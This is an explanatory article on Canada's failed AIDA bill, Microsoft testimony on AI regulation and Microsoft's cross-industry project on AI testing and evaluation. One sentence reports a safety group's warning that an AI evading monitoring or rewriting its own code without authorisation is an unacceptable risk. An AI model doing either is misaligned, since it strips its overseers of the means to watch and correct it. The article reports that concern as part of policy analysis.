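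An honest mistake in an impact assessment would not have met that test. Most firms had more reason to worry about the regulatory offences, because a company could be prosecuted over duties whose details were still unclear. Foster said that criminal provisions would have a worse chilling effect if the requirements were badly drafted.

Craig Deckard's claim about the OECD is plausible if it means criminal offences within a general AI law. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on administrative fines. But very few OECD members had a general AI law in early 2024, so there was little to compare. Some members had already criminalised particular uses of AI. Britain, for example, had just outlawed sharing sexual deepfakes without consent.

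The witnesses gave the committee a misleading answer about the size of the fines. Brad Vis, a Conservative MP, asked whether any other AI legislation had a fine of up to 5% of global revenue. All four companies said they knew of none, with Craig Deckard answering "No, especially for the criminal provisions." Yet the agreed EU text allowed fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and 3% for most other breaches. It was not yet in force, but the companies had used it as their benchmark for much of the hearing.

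### Trust and the charge of wanting no regulation

Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party asked why MPs should trust the companies while Canada waited for a law. He listed penalties each had paid elsewhere, including Microsoft's $3 million for selling software to sanctioned customers and $20 million over children's privacy. Craig Deckard said she lacked the expertise to discuss the first case, and offered to follow up on whether the second had affected Canadian children. She added that Parliament could still move quickly on the bill if it adjusted the rules for high-impact and general-purpose systems.

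That did not answer his question about trust, but AIDA partly did. It would have let the Commissioner order a company to hand over its assessment of whether a system was high-impact, and then tell the company in writing whether the Commissioner agreed. A law like AIDA would therefore have added an outside check that internal company reviews, including Microsoft's, lack even when they are well run.

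Garon raised two broader objections. He first asked whether elected legislators could legitimately define high impact differently from industry. Foster agreed that they could, but said companies should not have to spend limited resources on complex assessments, some of which cost millions of dollars, when these might be unnecessary.

Near the end, Garon said that the witnesses supported regulation, found this bill inadequate, and suggested amending a long list of other laws instead. He asked whether this was a clever way of saying that they wanted no regulation. Foster said it was not, and that existing regulators could act faster than a new law. Another MP noticed that Craig Deckard wanted to add something, but the chair had run out of time.

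Garon's charge fits Microsoft less well than it fits Amazon, Google and Meta. According to Hemmadi, those three companies urged the government to leave AI rules to each sector's regulators. Craig Deckard suggested other laws for deepfakes, but otherwise argued for amending AIDA. But she wanted more consultation with other industries first, and further delay could hurt a bill that had already spent nearly 20 months in Parliament.

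### Microsoft's position before the US Senate

Five months before the Canadian hearing, on 12 September 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he supported a bipartisan framework for regulating AI from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The framework included licensing for developers of advanced general-purpose models. Smith also called for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure.

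Like Smith, Craig Deckard focused on high-risk uses in her evidence. But Smith accepted special scrutiny for the most capable models whatever their eventual use, while she spoke of general-purpose systems mainly as low-risk technology that, in her view, the bill wrongly covered. The two positions are compatible if only the most powerful models need a licence, but she did not propose that distinction to the committee.

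When Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, he concentrated on what the United States needed to compete in AI: electricity and faster permits, research funding, skilled workers, and exports. Licensing was less prominent than in his 2023 testimony. The change shows that Microsoft no longer led its case to Congress with new regulation. It doesn't prove that the company had abandoned its earlier proposal, because the 2025 hearing was about competition with China, while the 2023 hearing was about how to legislate.

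### What became of the bill

Bill C-27 died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament. The committee had not finished with it, so neither the minister's amendments nor Craig Deckard's recommendations became law. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, later reminded the same committee of AIDA's failure.

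The government has since introduced a new, separate privacy bill, C-36, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, which was at second reading in the House of Commons in August 2026. No general AI law has replaced AIDA. Canada relies instead on existing privacy, human rights and medical device law, and on a Treasury Board directive that governs automated decisions by federal institutions.

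The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology is still hearing the arguments made in 2024. In June 2026 a witness told the committee that regulation must not unduly slow innovation, and suggested borrowing from US state laws because companies already have to comply with them. At another recent hearing, the group AI Governance and Safety Canada repeated a warning it had given during the AIDA study that some AI capabilities, such as evading monitoring or rewriting the system's own code without authorisation, pose an unacceptable risk.

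## What she took from other industries about testing AI

In Ottawa, Craig Deckard offered Microsoft's experience as a guide for lawmakers. In a project that began in 2023, she and her colleagues have asked experts in fields such as aviation and medicine what people who govern AI can learn from the history of those fields. The project has focused on testing since 2024.

### From global institutions to eight industries

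After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many people looked to international bodies in other fields as models for governing AI. Microsoft held a workshop in 2023 to examine those comparisons. Craig Deckard told Sullivan that almost every function of such bodies had some place in AI, including building consensus on research, setting industry standards and managing extreme risks. But each body had grown out of its own historical moment, so nobody could simply copy one.

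Microsoft published the lessons as a book, *Global Governance*, in May 2024. Her team discussed them at roundtables around the world, where people kept asking why the project had not studied medicines or cybersecurity. The team decided to add both and narrow the subject to testing, because many policymakers saw testing as a way to build trust in AI. It found two more fields to study, genome editing by reading the literature and nanoscience by looking for other general-purpose technologies.

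In December 2024 the Office of Responsible AI brought together independent experts from eight fields. They began by discussing how each field defined risk and where it had managed to set thresholds. The wider project covered what to test, who should do it and when, which methods to use, and how to know whether the results are reliable. Microsoft's June 2025 article *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* describes approaches that fall into three rough groups.

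| Fields | How they use testing | What the experts reported |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy, medicines | Strict tests before a product goes into use | Strong assurance of safety, but expensive and slow to adapt |
| Cybersecurity, bank stress testing | Flexible tests, often meant to reveal risks more than to trigger enforcement | Suits systems that depend heavily on changing surroundings |
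| Genome editing, nanoscience | Tests fitted to a particular use | Hard to set risk thresholds in the abstract |

The article shares its main title with the experts' written case studies and with an August 2025 Microsoft white paper that makes recommendations to policymakers.

### Why no single field fits

Craig Deckard's team met the day after the workshop, hoping to choose one or two fields as models for AI, but nobody could. She found it most useful to distinguish "vertical" fields such as aviation, which deal with one kind of product, from "horizontal" technologies that many industries use. Experts from the vertical fields could say fairly quickly where they set risk thresholds, while those from horizontal ones such as genome editing and nanoscience said it depended on the use.

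Dionne's case study of nanoscience shows why. Nanomaterials can carry drugs to particular cells, speed up chemical reactions, and make building materials stronger and lighter. These uses expose people to the materials in different ways, so knowing a safe limit for one use doesn't help much in setting one for another. In Sullivan's episode on genome editing, the bioethicist Alta Charo similarly distinguished hazards, which are possible sources of harm, from risks, which depend on how people are exposed to them. Regulators in Charo's field mostly oversee applications of the technology rather than the technology itself.

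AI is similar in that the same model can summarise a meeting or advise a doctor. But Craig Deckard's team included these two fields because they were general-purpose technologies, so their being the best fit is unsurprising. The result also agrees with the argument for regulating by use that she made in Canada ten months before the workshop.

Her other main finding was that early regulatory choices are hard to reverse, and according to Microsoft, experts from all eight fields agreed. Leniency can be as hard to undo as strict rules. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Microsoft's episode on cybersecurity that people had built the internet without security in mind. He saw AI as a chance to set standards at the start.

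### Medicines and software compared

Craig Deckard told Sullivan she was surprised that regulators of medicines put most of their effort into tests before sale. They may also require monitoring or further studies afterwards, but these do not always happen, because companies have less incentive to do them and regulators lack the resources to enforce every requirement.

Software companies rely much more on finding problems after release. Security researchers look for flaws in products and report them to the manufacturer, which can then fix the flaws before attackers learn of them. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and some companies pay "bug bounties" for the reports. Craig Deckard suggested that these practices may have developed because software companies did less testing before sale.

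The experts' evidence strongly supports the first part of her account of medicines. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, told Sullivan that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a "veto player", meaning it can refuse to let a drug onto the market. Before the FDA decides, a company usually tests the drug for toxicity in healthy people, then tries it on patients, and finally runs large randomised trials to find out whether it works. Benamouzig and Carpenter argue in their case study that the FDA's veto underpins a vast system of experiments, because a company cannot earn money from a drug without authorisation.

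Carpenter said in the podcast that regulators who approve drugs on less evidence must also require some later checks, but he did not say how often companies fail to carry them out. Outside the project, Undark's *Approve First, Ask Questions Later* describes how the FDA approved L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, before anyone had studied its long-term safety. The manufacturer had to promise more research. Prescrire's *Medicines* cites a study of follow-up research that German authorities had requested, and argues that checks after a drug goes on sale are too weak to make up for lighter testing beforehand. Craig Deckard's claim about missed follow-up therefore looks sound, though these sources do not show how common the problem is.

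Her account of software needs more qualification. Since the 1960s, when several people could first use one computer at the same time, many experts have wanted to set security standards and test systems against them. The industry tried this, and Baker, whose case study tells the history, calls the results "at best a partial success". Craig Deckard may still be right that most software was tested less before sale than medicines were, but her explanation for bug bounties remains only a possibility, which is how she presented it.

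The idea of applying these practices to AI has spread well beyond Microsoft. NTIA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms*, part of a US government report, records proposals for AI bug bounties, and Microsoft has extended its own bounty programmes to AI products. But reports of flaws help only if someone can act on them. HackerOne's *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order* cites a 92% rise in one year in flaws reported on its platform, with repairs lagging far behind. HackerOne sells bug bounty services, so it has an interest in the subject, but the backlog it describes is a problem for any plan that relies on fixing AI after release.

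### Rigor, standardization and interpretability

Craig Deckard named three conditions that tests must meet before anyone can rely on them in governing AI. Rigor means defining a risk, and measuring it, in a scientifically valid way. Standardization means having an accepted method for running the test and recording its results. Interpretability here means that people can understand what a result implies for their decisions, including where it may not apply. (AI researchers also use the word for work on how models function internally, which is a different subject.)

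Chad Atalla, an applied scientist at Microsoft Research, described to Sullivan a test that checks whether a language model infers sensitive facts about people, such as their religion or sexuality, from what they say or how they sound. Suppose an insurer wants to run this test on a customer service chatbot. The insurer and the figures here are invented.

Rigor requires the testers to decide which facts count as sensitive, and whether an inference counts only if the chatbot states it or also if it changes the chatbot's advice. Standardization requires a shared set of conversations and scoring rules, so that if one laboratory finds improper inferences in three conversations out of 100, another would get a similar result.

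To interpret that figure, the insurer needs to know which languages the test covered and how reliable the scoring was. Microsoft, for instance, often uses a second AI model to score responses and compares its ratings with those of people. Most importantly, the insurer needs to know whether the chatbot had access to customer files during the test. If it did not, the real product could make many more inferences, and the 3% figure would be a poor basis for launching it.

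### Testing the product as well as the model

The missing customer files illustrate why Craig Deckard wants more system-level evaluation, or testing a finished application in the setting where people will use it. Most attention so far has gone to model-level evaluation, or testing a model by itself. She said good practice was less developed for systems than for models, even though the setting often changes the risk.

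Atalla gave the example of building a model into Outlook to help people write emails. Once that use has been chosen, testers know the task and the likely users, and no longer have to guess at the model's possible uses. Craig Deckard acknowledged that testing sector by sector seems to take more time, but thought it might also save effort because testers would understand the risks better. She also expects good system tests to encourage wider use of AI, which would benefit Microsoft commercially.

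Microsoft's later experience with agents supports her technical point. For example, testing the model alone could not reveal that someone had given an email agent access to the wrong mailbox.

System tests before release have limits too. Atalla pointed out that a risk includes both an event and its effects on people, and that AI testers mostly measure the event. They assume that a particular behaviour will lead to a particular harm, much as cancer researchers may use the size of a tumour to predict survival. To check that assumption, researchers would need interviews and years-long studies. Atalla did not want to hold up every product for such studies, but did want someone to fund or require them. Craig Deckard similarly welcomed a new team at Britain's AI Security Institute that studies AI's effects on society.

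### What small firms need

Of her three conditions, Craig Deckard expected standardization to speed up progress the most. Small firms cannot spend as much on testing as large ones, and many will never help develop the methods. Standards would give these firms tests and results they could use.

Other guests in the series described what happens without that help. Martin recalled that British guidance once told small businesses living "hand to mouth" to adopt defences designed to withstand a hostile state. Timo Minssen, a law professor in Copenhagen, said that trials of high-risk medical devices can cost millions of dollars and keep small companies out of the market.

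Martin advised organisations to let standards take them "80, 90% of the way" and then use their own judgement. A small firm without specialists may be able to run a standard test but struggle to judge whether it suits the firm's product. It would need the test's developer to explain the test's limits in plain terms, so standardization without interpretability is of little use to small firms.

### Partnerships and public reporting

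Craig Deckard thought different organisations should do different parts of this work. The Frontier Model Forum, which Microsoft helped to found, lets leading AI developers agree on good practice. She wanted governments to help advance the science and standards of testing, and praised the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and an international network of similar institutes. Those bodies concentrate on models, while Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot pairs companies that use AI applications with specialist testers, who examine the applications where they could have serious consequences.

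Martin's experience suggests that the Singapore model is promising. He said committees formed to "strengthen partnerships" had achieved little in cybersecurity, while his centre got excellent results by paying companies for specific technical work that the market would not provide. Pairing a tester with a real application also gives the partners specific work to do.

Companies use the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary scheme that the OECD runs for the G7, to describe publicly how they manage AI risk. Craig Deckard called the framework a first round from which everyone could learn what information is useful to customers, policymakers and the public.

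Microsoft's April 2025 report shows both the value and the weakness of this approach. In it, Microsoft acknowledges that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings, and that scientifically valid methods for testing generative AI are still new. But Microsoft answers only "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, though its next answer describes how it handles incidents. The framework's questions are about practices, so a company can explain at length how it tests its products without publishing the results.

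### Dangers that do not depend on the product

Testing AI by how it will be used works poorly for some of the gravest risks. In its Hiroshima report, Microsoft lists three kinds of capability that it tracks in its most advanced models: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping them carry out major cyberattacks, and completing expert-level work autonomously. Someone who wants to build a weapon will not run a system-level evaluation, so the developer has to find the danger in the model and decide on a limit before release.

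Craig Deckard said that AI needs both model-level and system-level evaluation, and both testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Because resources are finite, she added, people must choose deliberately who does each. Her position is reasonable, but it leaves open which tests should come first when money is short and what result should keep a model off the market.

If Microsoft rates a tracked capability in one of its own models as a high or critical risk, the model needs further review and safeguards before release. The company promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough. Outside experts take part in the evaluations, but Microsoft makes the decision.

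Drug regulation suggests a stricter approach. Carpenter argued that without the FDA's veto there would be fewer randomised trials, and probably weaker evidence about which drugs work. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* (2024) draws a similar lesson for AI, that a regulator can make a secretive industry produce information about safety. It also concedes that the FDA's rules hinder competition and that its reliance on company fees raises ethical concerns. Craig Deckard's point about neglected follow-up can still hold, because a strong barrier to entry can produce good evidence before sale but leave too little effort for follow-up afterwards.

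The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease at a particular dose, and a general-purpose model has no such defined use. The closest parallel in AI would therefore be compulsory system-level testing for high-risk products, such as a tool that recommends treatments. The most dangerous model capabilities would need a separate limit.

Governments did more pre-release testing of models in 2026, but it was voluntary. In May, Microsoft announced agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute to test its frontier models and their safeguards (*Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, 2026). Google and xAI also agreed to pre-deployment testing, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

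On 2 June the US president signed an order with a voluntary 30-day testing period for highly capable models. AEI's *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI* reports that an earlier version had set a longer period, and that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, reportedly opposed it because he feared losing ground to China. Experts from all eight fields had described this kind of trade-off between safety and innovation to Microsoft.

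Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Anthropic had given the institute access to its Mythos model, so the institute was able to test it that April and publish its findings within a week of the announcement. Under voluntary arrangements like this, a government tester can warn of a danger, but the company still decides whether to release the model.
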